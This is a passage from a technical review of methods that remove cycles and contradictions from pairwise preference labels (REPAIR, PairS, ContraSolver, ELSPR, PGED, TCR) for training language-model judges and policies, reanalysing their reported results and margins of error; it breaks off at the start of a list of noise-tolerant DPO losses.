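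If the repaired dataset includes each pair twice, its 30,900 comparisons contain 15,450 different pairs, only 650 more than the original 14,800 (6.6 pairs per instance instead of 6.29). Repair also drops pairs that the ranking ties, so if the original data contains no repeated pairs, the number of newly inferred pairs would be 650 plus the number dropped. If the repaired dataset includes each pair only once, at least 16,100 pairs are new.

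The gain in commutativity may come partly from showing the judge each pair in both orders. A judge trained to pick A whether A comes before or after B learns directly that order is irrelevant. Swapping the responses in the original data produces such examples without any ranking. The experiment doesn't include a control trained on the flipped labels in both orders, so it doesn't show how much repair adds to this simple change.

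### Equal amounts of data

Liu and colleagues also ran a comparison with the repaired set randomly cut to the size of the flipped set. In other runs, they used the full repaired set but replaced the win-loss rate with Elo or Bradley-Terry. The following table combines both sets of runs because they share the same untrained and flipped-label results.

| Training set | Human agreement | s_tran(5) | s_comm | s_neg |
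|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained judge) | 62.9 | 84.7 | 68.2 | 64.0 |
| 10% of labels flipped | 71.3 | 92.4 | 79.6 | 60.9 |
| Repaired, equal size | 69.1 | 96.3 | 88.9 | 61.7 |
| Repaired with negated questions, equal size | 68.8 | 96.2 | 86.2 | 84.5 |
| Repaired, full size, win-loss rate | 70.5 | 97.5 | 89.4 | – |
| Repaired, full size, Elo | 71.4 | 97.7 | 89.7 | – |
| Repaired, full size, Bradley-Terry | 71.2 | 98.6 | 91.0 | – |

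With training sets of equal size, repair still raised transitivity by 3.9 points, so the gain does not depend on more data or more training updates. However, human agreement fell by 2.2 points.

Liu and colleagues argue that the comparison between datasets of unequal size is valid because REPAIR draws all its extra pairs from the flipped data, without outside knowledge. They attribute the lower human agreement at equal size to random sampling, which discards some of the information in the repaired set, and note that they didn't use a sampling strategy designed to limit this loss.

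The first reply is reasonable for someone with a fixed set of labels, who can expand it using only computing time. But they could also use that time to train longer on the original labels. A fair comparison would train on the flipped set for about four passes instead of two, so that both models received the same number of updates.

On the second reply, random sampling could indeed lose a lot of information. If the repaired set shows every pair in both orders, choosing 14,800 of its 30,900 comparisons at random leaves only about 11,300 different pairs, because many pairs survive in both orders. The flipped set has up to 14,800 different pairs. Choosing one order of each pair would keep almost all of the repaired set's 15,450 pairs and test the explanation directly. The sampled set did nearly as well as the full one on consistency, so the loss of information, if it is the cause, mainly affected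 accuracy.

The choice of ranking method made little difference. Bradley-Terry had the highest transitivity and commutativity, and Elo had the highest human agreement, but the three methods were within 0.9 points on agreement, 1.1 on transitivity and 1.6 on commutativity. The methods may also have produced different numbers of pairs, since the win-loss rate ties many responses that the other two separate. In the October 2024 version, Liu and colleagues describe the win-loss rate as a proof of concept, not the best-performing choice. The later results fit that description, but they are too close to establish a winner.

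### A second run, with labels from GPT-3.5

Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment on 1,000 questions from MS MARCO, a benchmark of search questions, using 800 for training and 200 for testing. A keyword search had found ten passages for each question, and GPT-3.5-turbo had ranked them by relevance. The "human agreement" they report here is therefore agreement with GPT-3.5.

| Training set | Agreement with GPT-3.5 | s_tran(5) | s_comm | s_neg |
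|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained judge) | 57.2 | 74.2 | 68.5 | 64.7 |
| Perturbed labels | 74.7 | 86.7 | 81.1 | 62.9 |
| Repaired | 75.0 | 91.3 | 85.9 | 63.1 |
| Repaired, with negated questions | 74.9 | 90.2 | 86.2 | 85.5 |

As with the human labels, transitivity and commutativity rose, by 4.6 and 4.8 points respectively, while agreement barely changed. These labels should suit repair unusually well because each question's labels come from a single ranking, which is the correct order for the method to recover. They had no cycles until the team added noise. Human labels may not have a correct order, so this run supports the claim about consistency more than the claim about human preferences.

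### Margins of error

Liu and colleagues report one score per model without a margin of error. Their tables still give a rough idea of how much scores vary by chance, because the untrained judge appears twice on Summarize from Feedback. Its human agreement is 64.3% in one table and 62.9% in the other, and its transitivity is 81.1% and 84.7%. Both results come from the same untrained model, so the differences must come from the test, perhaps from a new random draw of 200 instances. The 3.6-point difference in transitivity is as large as the main effect of repair. Comparing models on the same instances removes only part of this variation.

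Results for the judge trained on flipped labels differ even more between the tables. Its commutativity is 88.4% in the main experiment and 79.6% in the later one, a gap of 8.8 points. The untrained judge's gap is only 2.0 points, so the choice of test instances probably doesn't explain the larger gap, but a different set of random flips or a different training run might. The estimated effect of full-size repair on commutativity is therefore 2.8 points with one baseline and 9.8 with the other.

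Estimating the margin of error for human agreement requires two assumptions. The first is how many independent observations the 200 test instances provide. The number is 200 if the labels within an instance are fully dependent, and about 1,258 if they are independent and the test instances have as many labels as the training instances. The second is how often two judges give different verdicts on the same pair, because pairs on which they agree can't affect the difference between their scores. If the judges differ on a share d of n independent pairs, the standard error of the difference between their scores is about √(d/n).

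| Independent observations | Pairs with different verdicts | 95% margin for the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10% | ±4.4 points |
| 200 | 20% | ±6.2 points |
| 1,258 | 10% | ±1.7 points |
| 1,258 | 20% | ±2.5 points |

The 0.2-point drop in the main experiment is well within all these margins. The 2.2-point drop at equal size exceeds only the margin for 1,258 independent observations and judges that differ on 10% of pairs. Each judge changes its own verdict on roughly 10–20% of pairs when the summaries swap places, so two separately trained judges probably differ on more than 10%. The drop at equal size may therefore be real or due to chance.

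Failing to detect a loss in human agreement does not show that repair maintains it. In the two full-size comparisons on human labels with the win-loss rate, agreement fell by an average of 0.5 points. If 20% of verdicts differ and the two tests are independent, the margin of error on that average is between 1.7 and 4.4 points, depending on how many independent observations each test provides. The true change could therefore be a loss of as much as two to five points or a gain of as much as one to four. Measuring the difference to within one point would take about 7,700 independent labeled pairs. Liu and colleagues write in their summary for a general audience that the models kept their ability to agree with human values, but the experiment measured only how often a judge picked the same summary as a labeler.

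The evidence for higher transitivity is stronger. Repair with the win-loss rate raised transitivity by an average of 4.4 points over the two full-size comparisons on Summarize from Feedback and the one on MS MARCO. The margin of error is about ±3 points, even if each instance contributes a single all-or-nothing result and no errors cancel between the judges. This margin assumes that the three tests are independent, and it doesn't cover variation between training runs, which the gap in commutativity suggests may be large. But transitivity rose in every comparison of a repaired set with its flipped baseline, including the one at equal size.

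Higher transitivity does not necessarily mean higher agreement with humans. Liu and colleagues reported in the October 2024 version that the correlation between the two was below 0.05 on every dataset. The SummEval scores they list for ten judges answering directly give a correlation of about 0.53. With only ten judges, the 95% interval runs from roughly −0.15 to 0.87, so those scores do not settle whether transitivity and human agreement are correlated.

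### What the missing comparisons would show

The experiment has no model trained on the original, unflipped labels. Liu and colleagues flipped labels because the originals were relatively clean, so their results show how repair handles damage they added, but not whether it would improve a judge trained on the labels people gave. A model trained on the original labels would also show how much harm the flips did, and so how much there was to restore.

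The harm to accuracy may have been slight. Suppose a share P of labelers prefers summary A to summary B. After 10% of labels have been flipped at random, the chance that a label favors A is

0.9P + 0.1(1 − P) = 0.1 + 0.8P.

This is above 50% exactly when P is. If 70% of labelers prefer A, for example, 66% of the noisy labels still favor it. A judge with enough data would therefore pick the same winner from the noisy labels as from the clean ones. With limited data, though, the flips slow learning. Under the flip model, the number of labels needed grows with the inverse square of the gap between the error rate and 50%, so 14,800 labels with these extra flips are worth about 9,500 without them. This is like losing a third of the data, which may not lower agreement much. If so, human agreement stayed level because there was little to repair, and the test is weak evidence about noise that does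 more harm.

Random flips are also easier to repair than a systematic bias, such as a preference for longer summaries. The simulated noise adds no such bias beyond any already in the original labels.

The paper also doesn't report what share of the flipped labels REPAIR restored. The team knew which labels they had flipped, so they could have counted how many the ranking corrected, dropped or left wrong, and how many correct labels it reversed. These counts would measure the quality of the repaired data without training a model on it.

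A small example shows why the share could be low. Suppose five summaries have the true order 1 to 5, and labelers compare six pairs: 1 with 2, 1 with 3, 1 with 5, 2 with 3, 3 with 4, and 4 with 5. This is close to the dataset's average of 6.29 comparisons per instance. If exactly one of the six labels is wrong, the win-loss ranking has the following effect:

| Wrong label | Result after repair |
|---|---|
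| 5 over 1 | Corrected |
| 3 over 1 | Dropped because of a tie |
| 2 over 1 | Still wrong |
| 3 over 2 | Still wrong |
| 4 over 3 | Still wrong |
| 5 over 4 | Still wrong |

Even when all six labels are correct, repair reverses one of them. Summary 3 has one win and two losses, for a rate of −1/3, while summary 4 has one win and one loss, for a rate of 0, so repair puts 4 above 3. All these repaired sets are free of cycles, whether or not their labels are correct.

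If the real data behaves like this example, repair would make the training labels much more consistent but not much more accurate. A judge trained on them could then become more transitive while agreeing with humans about as often as before, as happened in the experiment. The published scores don't show whether this explains the result or whether the flips did little harm to begin with.

### Sorting with a judge: PairS

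Inconsistent verdicts cause problems when a program uses them to sort. *Aligning with Human Judgement* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) introduced Pairwise-Preference Search (PairS), which ranks texts by having a judge compare them in pairs. The researchers had found that language models' numerical scores matched human scores poorly, even after being adjusted to the human distribution. On SummEval, the adjustment increased the average error from 0.78 to 0.86.

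The basic version of PairS is merge sort with the judge making each comparison. It splits the texts into small groups, sorts each group, and merges the sorted lists. To merge the list A, C with the list B, D, it compares A with B. If A wins, A goes first, and the program never compares A with D, because D already ranks below B. Merge sort needs at most 49 comparisons for 16 summaries, while comparing every pair takes 120.

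The saving depends on transitivity. If the judge would have preferred D to A, the program does not detect this. The program also shows each pair in only one order, so a judge that favors the first position can distort the result. To reduce this bias, a calibrated version averages the judge's probabilities over both orders, which requires twice as many calls to the model.

A more elaborate version keeps several candidate rankings during each merge, a technique called beam search. When the judge is unsure which text is better, the program tries both choices. When the judge is confident, it follows only the preferred one. The program measures uncertainty by the entropy of the verdict, −P log P − (1 − P) log(1 − P), which is highest when P, the probability that the judge prefers the first text, is 50%. Among the candidates, it favors the ranking with the highest product of probabilities for neighboring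 texts:

P(first beats second) × P(second beats third) × …

A product over all pairs would avoid assuming transitivity but would require comparing every pair. Liu, Zhou and colleagues describe the neighbor version as a compromise between accuracy and cost.

Liu and colleagues tested whether consistent judges produce better rankings by running PairS with five untrained judges on SummEval. They measured how closely each ranking matched the human one using Spearman correlation, scaled so that identical orders score 100 and unrelated orders average zero.

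| Judge | Human agreement | s_tran(5) | PairS | PairS, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 63.6 | 95.1 | 27.7 | 31.2 |
| Phi-3-mini | 65.6 | 92.8 | 33.9 | 38.0 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 66.3 | 82.5 | 33.5 | 36.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | 67.8 | 91.0 | 37.7 | 38.9 |
| Phi-3-medium | 68.8 | 96.2 | 38.9 | 41.3 |

The PairS paper concludes that more transitive judges do better with PairS. Its main example is Phi-3-mini, which slightly outperforms GPT-3.5-turbo despite lower human agreement. But Mistral-7B has the second-highest transitivity and produces the worst ranking. Across the five judges, the uncalibrated PairS score correlates at about 0.03 with transitivity and 0.98 with human agreement. Five judges are too few for precise estimates, but these results give no reason to prefer a transitive judge to an accurate one.

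The link between commutativity and the benefit of calibration is stronger. As expected, judges whose verdicts depend more on order gain more from averaging over both orders. Liu and colleagues list Phi-3-mini's commutativity as 46.9% in this comparison but 66.9% in their main table for the same task. The conclusion holds with either figure, since the correlation between commutativity and the gain from calibration is −0.94 with the first and −0.81 with the second.

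The MS MARCO run provides a more direct test, because it compares judges that started from the same model and trained on different versions of the same data:

| Training set | PairS | PairS, calibrated | Gain from calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained judge) | 18.7 | 22.1 | 3.4 |
| Perturbed labels | 58.1 | 60.3 | 2.2 |
| Repaired | 61.0 | 62.6 | 1.6 |

Repair improved the ranking by 2.9 points. Calibrating the judge trained on perturbed labels gave 2.2 points, about three quarters as much, without any repair, but it doubles the computation needed for every later ranking. The benefits partly add up, since the judge trained on repaired labels is still 2.3 points ahead when both judges are calibrated, so weaker position bias probably doesn't account for all of the improvement from repair.

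The scores are averages over 100 runs, but all the runs use the same 200 questions, so averaging doesn't remove the sampling error from the choice of questions. If the correlation has a standard deviation of 25 points across questions, each average has a standard error of about 1.8 points. The target rankings also come from GPT-3.5, so a higher score means that the judge's rankings are closer to GPT-3.5's, but not necessarily to the rankings people would give.

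### Judges, reward models and policies

These experiments all train a judge rather than a policy, so they provide no direct evidence about the text a policy would write after training on repaired labels.

The gains in consistency would also matter less for a reward model or a DPO policy, because their scores cannot form cycles or depend on which response comes first. Repair could help such models only by making their scores more accurate, and REPAIR showed no clear gain in accuracy. A reward model trained on the same flipped labels would have been a useful baseline for the judge. It would score 100% on transitivity and commutativity without any repair, so only human agreement would be left to compare.

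## Removing contradictions from labels made by language models

To test REPAIR, its developers had to add errors to a set of human labels that contained few cycles. A language model judge can compare every pair of responses to a prompt, and its verdicts often contain cycles without any added errors. ContraSolver, ELSPR, PGED and TCR are four methods that remove these cycles. ELSPR trains a judge, while the other three have been used to train policies. The REPAIR experiments did not train any policies.

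All four methods drop labels, as REPAIR does. None of them trains on reversed labels or on inferred pairs that nobody compared, both of which REPAIR uses.

### ContraSolver: training on the confident labels in a cycle

In *ContraSolver*, Zhang, Yin and Wan (2024) had a language model label its own responses and then trained it on some of those labels with DPO. The model writes several responses to a prompt, and a program removes duplicates and groups similar ones. For each remaining pair, the model estimates the probability that one response is better than the other. This probability is the confidence of the pair's arrow in the preference graph.

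The program first builds a maximum spanning tree, the most confident set of arrows that links all the responses without any loop. It then repeats two steps until no arrows are left:

1. It sets aside every remaining arrow that would close a cycle with the arrows it has kept, and marks the other arrows in that cycle as training pairs.
2. It goes through the rest from most to least confident, skips any that the kept arrows already imply, and keeps the next one.

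If no two confidences are equal, we can set aside the same arrows more simply by going through every arrow from most to least confident and setting aside each one that would close a cycle.

Suppose the model ranks A above B with 90% confidence, B above C with 80%, and C above A with 60%. The program sets aside C over A and trains the model on A over B and B over C, but not on A over C. Zhang and colleagues expect the model to start ranking A above C once training has strengthened the other two preferences. They prove that reversing every preference the program sets aside would leave a graph without cycles, but they do not prove that training makes the model reverse those preferences.

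The method also leaves out labels that do not contradict any others. If the same model prefers A, B and C to D, those three preferences are not part of any cycle, so the program does not train on them. Only two of the six labels on these four responses become training pairs.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on Llama-2-7B-Chat and Vicuna-7B, two open models from 2023. They also trained each model on the same number of pairs chosen either at random or for the highest confidence. In the following table, the first three tests for each model give the percentage of safe responses to harmful requests. A program identifies safe responses by searching for set phrases. The fourth test gives the percentage of film review continuations that a sentiment classifier rates as positive.

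| Model and test | Before training | Random pairs | Most confident pairs | ContraSolver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, SafeEdit | 56.7 | 56.2 | 63.0 | 68.4 |
| Llama-2, AdvBench | 65.8 | 71.9 | 86.0 | 90.0 |
| Llama-2, MaliciousInstruct | 62.0 | 70.0 | 83.0 | 84.0 |
| Llama-2, film reviews | 52.7 | 79.5 | 80.3 | 87.2 |
| Vicuna, SafeEdit | 13.8 | 21.8 | 14.4 | 26.7 |
| Vicuna, AdvBench | 7.9 | 21.2 | 21.4 | 21.7 |
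| Vicuna, MaliciousInstruct | 7.0 | 20.0 | 13.0 | 21.0 |
| Vicuna, film reviews | 60.2 | 65.1 | 66.5 | 72.1 |

ContraSolver had the highest score on every test, with an average gain of 18.1 points. But training on random pairs gained 10.0 points and training on the most confident pairs gained 12.7, so more than half of ContraSolver's gain came from training on the model's own labels, however they were chosen. ContraSolver beat the better of these two controls by 0.4 to 6.9 points, depending on the test.

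People also rated responses to 100 AdvBench prompts and found 91% harmless with ContraSolver and 86% with the most confident pairs. With so few prompts, the margin of error on this 5-point difference is about ±9 points if the two sets of ratings are independent.

The trained models contradicted themselves less often. Averaged over four datasets, the share of prompts with a cycle fell from 16.9% to 14.1% for Llama-2 and from 27.5% to 18.8% for Vicuna. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that resolving contradictions improves the model. However, they measured cycles on the responses they had used for training, and they don't report cycle rates for the two controls. A larger drop in cycles also did not always come with a larger improvement. On film reviews, Llama-2 gained 34.5 points while its cycle rate fell by 2.4, and Vicuna gained 11.9 points while its rate fell by 6.2.

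The method depends on confident preferences being more reliable. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has validated this assumption scientifically.

### ELSPR: filtering labels before training a judge

A small judge often learns from a larger judge's labels and may copy the contradictions in them. Yu and colleagues designed ELSPR to filter the labels before training. It finds groups of responses in which a path of arrows in the preference graph leads from each response to every other. It then orders the responses in each group by their wins and drops the labels that disagree with that order. About 80% of the labels remain.

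Because ELSPR reorders responses only within these groups, it never drops a label that isn't part of a cycle. In the earlier example with six responses, it would keep the correct label P over Q, which the win-loss rate reversed. This protection is weaker when swapping the order of the two responses often changes the judge's verdict. The resulting two-way arrows can merge many responses into one large group, and counting wins within that group can again remove correct labels.

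After training on the filtered labels, the judge left 50.50% of responses in non-transitive groups, compared with 64.28% after training on all the labels. Structural entropy, which measures how far the verdicts are from a strict order, fell by 0.088. The smaller training set probably doesn't explain these gains, because dropping a fifth of the labels at random would remove consistent and contradictory ones in proportion. But a single wrong verdict can make all seven responses to a question count as non-transitive, so the judge may have corrected only a few verdicts per question.

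Agreement with humans rose by 0.6 points. If the test used the roughly 650 AlpacaEval questions with human labels, and the two judges differed on 10–20% of them, the margin of error is between ±2.4 and ±3.4 points, so the true change could be a modest gain or a modest loss.

Yu and colleagues also had people check the labels themselves:

| Measure | Labels ELSPR kept | Labels ELSPR dropped |
|---|---|---|
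| Agreement between annotators | 52.6% | 34.4% |
| Agreement between the model's label and people | 80.6% | 51.2% |

The filter found labels that were much less reliable than the rest, without using human judgments. People also disagreed more about the pairs that ELSPR dropped, which suggests that many of these comparisons were hard. If the annotators could choose A, B or a tie, random answers would agree a third of the time, close to the 34.4% for the dropped labels.

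About half of the dropped labels matched the human choice, so the filter removed roughly as many good labels as bad ones. Reversing them would have been no better, because the reversed labels would match the human choice 48.8% of the time, assuming every pair has a winner.

These figures also help explain why human agreement hardly changed. With 80% of the labels kept, the full set matched people about 74.7% of the time, 24.7 points better than chance. The filtered set was 30.6 points better than chance but had a fifth fewer labels. Under the flip model, where a label's value grows with the square of the margin over chance, filtering is worth about as much as 23% more labels. That helps when labels are scarce, but a judge with plenty of training data would probably gain little. The estimate is generous because it assumes the dropped pairs would be as informative as the others if people labeled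 them correctly.

### PGED: combining several judges

When one judge's labels form a cycle, other judges' labels may help show which label is wrong. PGED, the method of Hu and colleagues, adds up the graphs of several judges, so each arrow's weight is the number of verdicts in its favor. It then removes a feedback arc set with the greedy method and ranks the responses, as described earlier.

#### Choosing among ten responses

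Hu and colleagues first used PGED to choose responses, without training any model. Qwen2-72B, a large open model from Alibaba, wrote ten responses to each question in five benchmarks covering programming, mathematics, general instructions and assistant tasks. Three much smaller models judged the responses, and PGED picked the top one for each question. The following scores are averages over the five benchmarks.

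| How the response was chosen | Average score |
|---|---|
| Qwen2-72B answers directly | 51.29 |
| Qwen2-72B as the only judge, cycles left in | 53.07 |
| The same judge, Elo | 53.63 |
| The same judge, merge sort | 53.71 |
| The same judge, Bradley-Terry | 53.88 |
| The same judge, cycles removed | 55.02 |
| Three small judges, majority vote | 53.73 |
| Three small judges, summed graph with cycles left in | 54.87 |
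| Three small judges, PGED | 56.98 |

Removing cycles added 2.1 points to the combined judges' score, with gains of 1.1 to 2.6 points on every benchmark. With Qwen2-72B as the only judge, the average gain was 1.95 points but much less even across benchmarks. HumanEval, the programming benchmark, rose from 60.97% to 68.90%, while the other four rose by an average of 0.5 points. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so about 13 more solved problems account for four fifths of the average gain. Hu and colleagues report these scores without margins of error.

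The version that leaves cycles in may also be weaker than necessary. PGED ranks each response by how many others it can reach along the arrows. Responses in a cycle can all reach one another, so they tie, and the program breaks ties alphabetically by name. If Hu and colleagues ranked the uncleaned graph the same way, the top response was chosen alphabetically whenever there was a cycle at the top of the graph. Part of the 2.1-point difference would then come from avoiding arbitrary choices, which ranking by wins minus losses could also do in many cases.

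A program can check the answers in four of the benchmarks, for example by checking the result of a calculation or running code against its tests. The scores on these four therefore show that PGED chose correct responses more often, without relying on another model's judgment. They do not measure how well PGED predicts which of two acceptable responses people prefer.

#### Ranking models

In another test, Hu and colleagues ranked 30 models by their responses to AlpacaEval questions and compared the result with the benchmark's own ranking. The rank correlation (scaled to 100), averaged over five ways of combining the rankings from separate questions, was 72.50 for PGED and 70.72 without cycle removal.

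The order of the steps mattered more. When the program cleaned each judge's graph separately and then combined the rankings, the correlation was 67.27, lower than with no cleaning. Cleaning too early may discard arrows that the other judges would have confirmed. Suppose one judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, while two others rank the responses A, B, C. The combined graph has three votes for A over B, three for B over C, and two against one for A over C. The majority directions form no cycle, so the program needs to delete only the single vote for C over A. In the first judge's graph alone, nothing distinguishes that vote from the other two, and the program may delete a correct one.

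#### Selecting data for fine-tuning

Hu and colleagues then had another model write eight responses to each of 5,000 UltraFeedback prompts, and fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on the response that PGED ranked highest for each prompt. Unlike DPO and reward model training, this fine-tuning imitates one response per prompt and does not use comparisons. The following scores are win rates against the model before fine-tuning.

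| Test set | Random response | Longest response | ContraSolver's choice | PGED's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 47.1 | 50.0 | 51.1 | 53.5 |
| LIMA | 58.5 | 59.2 | 59.0 | 60.8 |
| Koala | 60.5 | 64.0 | 63.4 | 65.9 |
| Self-Instruct | 44.6 | 50.6 | 50.8 | 52.5 |

PGED scored highest on every test set, averaging 58.2% compared with 52.7% for random selection. But selecting the longest response, which requires no judge, reached 56.0%, about 60% of that gain. If the scoring favors long responses, this comparison could also overstate the quality of PGED's selections. No run combined the judges without removing the cycles, so the experiment cannot show how much cycle removal contributed to the fine-tuning results.

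### TCR: cleaning the rewards during training

TCR applies the same kind of cleaning inside each step of reinforcement learning. Liu, Zhang and colleagues have the policy write a group of responses to each prompt, and a judge compares every pair. A program removes the labels that point backward in a greedy ordering and gives each response a reward s equal to its remaining wins minus its remaining losses. It then computes

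A_i = (s_i − μ) / (σ + ε),

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Training makes responses with a positive A_i more likely and those with a negative A_i less likely.

In the earlier example, the true order of four responses is A, B, C, D, but one wrong label puts D over A. The reward is wins minus losses, so A and B both receive +1. If the program removes the wrong label, the rewards become +2, +1, −1 and −2. After normalization, A gets 1.26 and B gets 0.63, so training favors the best response over the second best.

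When a group's labels contain no cycles, the full greedy method removes nothing, and TCR gives the same normalized rewards as the plain win rate, apart from any difference in how the two treat ties. TCR's effect depends on how often the judge's labels form cycles. With the judge and prompt in the main experiment, 6.7% of groups of four on RewardBench 2 contained a cycle. At the same error rate per label, about 39% of groups of eight would contain one. The rate in training may be higher, because all the responses come from one policy and are probably closer in quality.

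#### Results with five runs per method

Liu, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on 1,000 prompts from real user conversations, using group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares each response with others to the same prompt. Qwen3-32B was the judge. They also trained Qwen3-8B with a related algorithm, group sequence policy optimization (GSPO). The table gives the mean score and standard deviation over five runs on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests. GPT-4.1 scored the responses.

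| Reward | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49.1 ± 0.5 | 49.2 ± 0.6 |
| Separate score from 1 to 10 for each response | 48.4 ± 0.9 | 50.2 ± 1.1 |
| One ranking of the whole group | 49.4 ± 1.2 | 50.8 ± 0.7 |
| Pairwise win rate | 51.6 ± 1.0 | 51.9 ± 0.8 |
| Elo | 52.0 ± 1.1 | 50.9 ± 1.5 |
| TCR | 52.9 ± 1.1 | 52.5 ± 1.0 |

Most of the improvement came from using pairwise comparisons. TCR scored 1.3 points higher than the plain win rate for the larger model and 0.6 points higher for the smaller one. With five runs per method, the margins of error on these differences are about ±1.5 and ±1.3 points, so neither result is conclusive by itself.

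Results on the other benchmarks were mixed. On the first turn of MT-Bench, a conversation test scored out of 10, Qwen3-14B scored 8.06 with TCR and 7.58 with the plain win rate, a difference much larger than the variation between runs. But it reached 7.93 with separate scores, which involve no comparisons and so cannot form cycles. On WritingBench, TCR scored 0.12 points higher than the win rate with Qwen3-14B and 0.02 lower with Qwen3-8B.

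A test with four judge prompts gives better evidence that the gain on Arena-Hard is real. The prompts differ in how often the judge's labels form cycles.

| Judge prompt | Groups of four with a cycle | Win rate | Elo | TCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P2 | 6.7% | 50.6 | 51.0 | 51.8 |
| P3 | 5.7% | 50.2 | 50.6 | 51.4 |
| P4 | 2.3% | 51.6 | 52.0 | 52.4 |
| P5 | 6.3% | 51.2 | 50.6 | 52.9 |

TCR had the highest win rate under every prompt, by an average of 1.2 points. If all the runs are independent, the margin of error is about ±0.7 points, so cleaning probably helped slightly. Switching from P2 to a better prompt, P4, without cleaning raised the win rate by 1.0 point, about as much as the 1.2 points gained by cleaning the labels from P2.

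The scores for P2 are also about one point lower than in the main experiment, although the model, training algorithm, judge prompt and benchmark are the same. TCR's lead is nearly the same, 1.2 points compared with 1.3, so comparisons between methods are more reliable within one set of runs than across sets.

#### Dropping compared with reversing

Liu, Zhang and colleagues also tried simpler ways to handle cycles with Qwen3-14B. Removing labels at random scored 51.6, the same as leaving the cycles in, while reversing conflicting labels scored 51.0. They conclude that discarding a conflicting label is safer than training on its opposite. The human check of ELSPR's dropped labels is consistent with this, but the 0.6-point difference between these two runs is too small to be conclusive.

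TCR also scored higher than DPO on Qwen3-8B, 52.5 against 48.8. The DPO run used the best and worst of 16 responses to each prompt, according to the same judge. Cycle removal can explain little of the gap, because reinforcement learning with the plain win rate scored 51.9. The main difference is that reinforcement learning keeps collecting labels on new responses from the changing policy, while DPO trains on a fixed set of pairs. But fresh responses alone do not explain the gap, because a version of DPO that also generated new responses in each round scored 49.3.

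### How much any aggregation method would bring

The PGED and TCR experiments both measure the result of using comparisons without removing cycles, so the table below shows the gain from using comparisons separately from the gain due to cycle removal. The first two rows give average scores over the five response-selection benchmarks, and the last two give scores on Arena-Hard.

| Experiment | No comparisons | Comparisons, cycles left in | Other aggregation methods | Cycles removed |
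|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing responses, one judge | 51.3 | 53.1 | 53.6–53.9 | 55.0 |
| Choosing responses, three judges | 51.3 | 54.9 | 53.7–54.1 | 57.0 |
| Training Qwen3-14B | 49.1 | 51.6 | 49.9–52.5 | 52.9 |
| Training Qwen3-8B | 49.2 | 51.9 | 50.9 | 52.5 |

Between 48% and 82% of each total gain comes from using the comparisons without removing their cycles. Other aggregation methods can add part of the rest. For example, with one judge choosing responses, Elo gave 0.6 points more than the uncleaned graph, Bradley-Terry gave 0.8 more, and cycle removal gave 1.95 more.

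In the training experiments, the choice of aggregation method is hard to distinguish from chance. HodgeRank, which fits scores to the comparisons by least squares, reached 52.5 with Qwen3-14B, only 0.4 points below TCR. If a judge compares all n responses in a group, the least-squares score of each response is

(wins − losses) / n.

This is the win rate on a different scale, and normalization removes that difference, so HodgeRank and the plain win rate should give the policy identical rewards apart from their treatment of ties. Yet their scores differ by 0.9 points, more than two thirds of TCR's lead over the win rate in the same experiments. Liu, Zhang and colleagues attribute TCR's advantage over the classical methods to better noise removal, but a gap of 0.4 points is too small to support that explanation.

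Rank Centrality was the clear exception, at 49.9. With one label per pair and no imaginary wins, a response that beats all the others gets the entire score, so the policy learns nothing about the order of the rest. The low result may be due more to the lack of imaginary wins than to a general weakness of the method.

### What carries over to human labels

A language model that scores a trained policy may share biases with the model that labeled the policy's training data. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored the policies trained with TCR, and GPT-4 scored ContraSolver's summaries and its responses to general instructions. None of these models scored a policy trained on its own labels. But if the scorer and the labeler both favor long or elaborate responses, training can raise the score without making the responses better for people. Removing cycles from the labels would not remove this shared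 bias.

The evidence from people is limited. It consists mainly of ratings of ContraSolver's responses to 100 prompts, the check of ELSPR's labels, and a 0.6-point rise in agreement between ELSPR's judge and people. The label check is the most relevant to human data, because people tended to disagree about the same pairs on which a model contradicted itself. Cycles can therefore help identify hard comparisons, even if they do not show which response is better.

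Human datasets contain far fewer contradictions for these methods to remove. Summarize from Feedback has so few cycles that ELSPR and the full greedy method would leave nearly all of its labels unchanged, and ContraSolver, which trains only on pairs from cycles, would have almost no data. Any effect on the trained model would probably be too small to detect.

Collecting human labels as dense as a language model judge's would be expensive. In PGED's fine-tuning experiment, three judges comparing every pair among eight responses to 5,000 prompts would give 420,000 verdicts, more than six times as many comparisons as in Summarize from Feedback. A smaller test, comparing every pair among five responses to 200 prompts, is affordable and takes 2,000 human judgments, or 6,000 with three annotators per pair. Researchers could apply each method to one annotator's labels and check the result against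 the majority of the other annotators, without training a model.

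## How ranking compares with filtering, relabeling and noise-tolerant training

Reward models and DPO policies give each response a single score, so the rankings they produce are always consistent and may not need repair. Wrong labels can still make the scores less accurate, but several other methods address that problem, and most of them work on datasets with only one pair per prompt.

### What a reward model does with a cycle

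Suppose the labels on three responses are A over B, B over C and C over A. A reward model's loss on these labels is

−log σ(r_A − r_B) − log σ(r_B − r_C) − log σ(r_C − r_A).

The three score differences always add up to zero, so their average is zero. Because −log σ is convex, the average loss per label is at least −log σ(0) = log 2, or about 0.69. The loss reaches that minimum only when all three scores are equal. Scores of 1, 0 and −1, for example, raise it to 0.92. The same proof applies to DPO, with β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] as the score of response y.

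The three labels therefore cancel out if the model has no other data. In practice, the same weights score the responses to every prompt, so the model may already have learned from other prompts to score A above C. Training on the cycle then pulls the scores back together. Dropping all three labels, as the win-loss rate does, prevents this.

Training a reward model is already a form of rank aggregation. If each response's score were a separate free parameter, the training loss would be the negative Bradley-Terry log-likelihood. A reward model instead computes scores from the text, so it also learns from comparisons on other prompts, which repair within a single prompt does not use.

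Repair can also discard information about how strong a preference is. If three of five annotators prefer A to B, the loss on the original labels is lowest when the model gives A a 60% chance of being preferred. Repair replaces the five labels with A over B, and the loss on that label keeps falling as the model's probability for A rises toward 100%.

### Losses that allow for wrong labels

Let z be the preferred response's score minus the rejected one's, and L(z) = −log σ(z) the ordinary loss. Two variants of DPO assume that each label is wrong with probability ε:

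- Conservative DPO: (1 − ε) L(z) + ε L(−z)
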